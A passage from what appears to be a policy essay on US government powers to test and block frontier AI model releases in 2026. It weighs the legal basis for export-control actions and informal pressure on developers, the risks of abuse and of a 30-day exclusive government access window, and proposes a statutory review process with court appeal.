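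Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone and restored it on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that officials had vetted. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the administration had not published it.

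There is a good case for giving governments some power to block AI releases. A government that could not stop the release of a model able to help make a pandemic would be failing at a basic duty. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. An article in Just Security argues that the classified test is a solid basis for a proper review, and that the order's main fault is that it does not bind anyone.

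The critics object mainly to how officials are using the power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control law is a strained basis for the action against Anthropic. In May 2025, the administration itself had repealed the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Another article in Just Security argues that the president could not have lawfully imposed licensing without an act of Congress. An informal system avoids that obstacle because when a company gives in to pressure, a court has little to review.

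Informal pressure also makes abuse easier. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards on military uses of Claude. Since the standard is secret, nobody outside the government can check whether officials withdrew Fable because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

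Under the order, the government may also have a model for up to 30 days that nobody else outside the developer can use, and it then has a say in who gets the model next. This kind of control worries researchers who study coups. A month is short, but the arrangement would recur with every major release.

How much a 30-day delay in public release improves safety depends on why open models follow closed ones so quickly. If Chinese companies learn mostly by distilling public American models, the delay also sets them back by about 30 days. On Raschka's figure, defenders would have around 120 days instead of 93 before an open model caught up. If the Chinese companies would reach the same level through their own research, a dangerous open model would appear at the same time regardless, and the delay would affect only who had the American model in the meantime.

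Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests a way to keep most of the benefit while reducing the danger. Congress could pass a law that sets public criteria, lets companies appeal to a court, and requires officials to give reasons and send the results to more than one branch of government. The test questions could stay secret. If the court had to decide quickly, these safeguards would slow a review by a few days at most, and they would make it much harder for officials to use safety as an excuse to punish a company or keep the best models for themselves.
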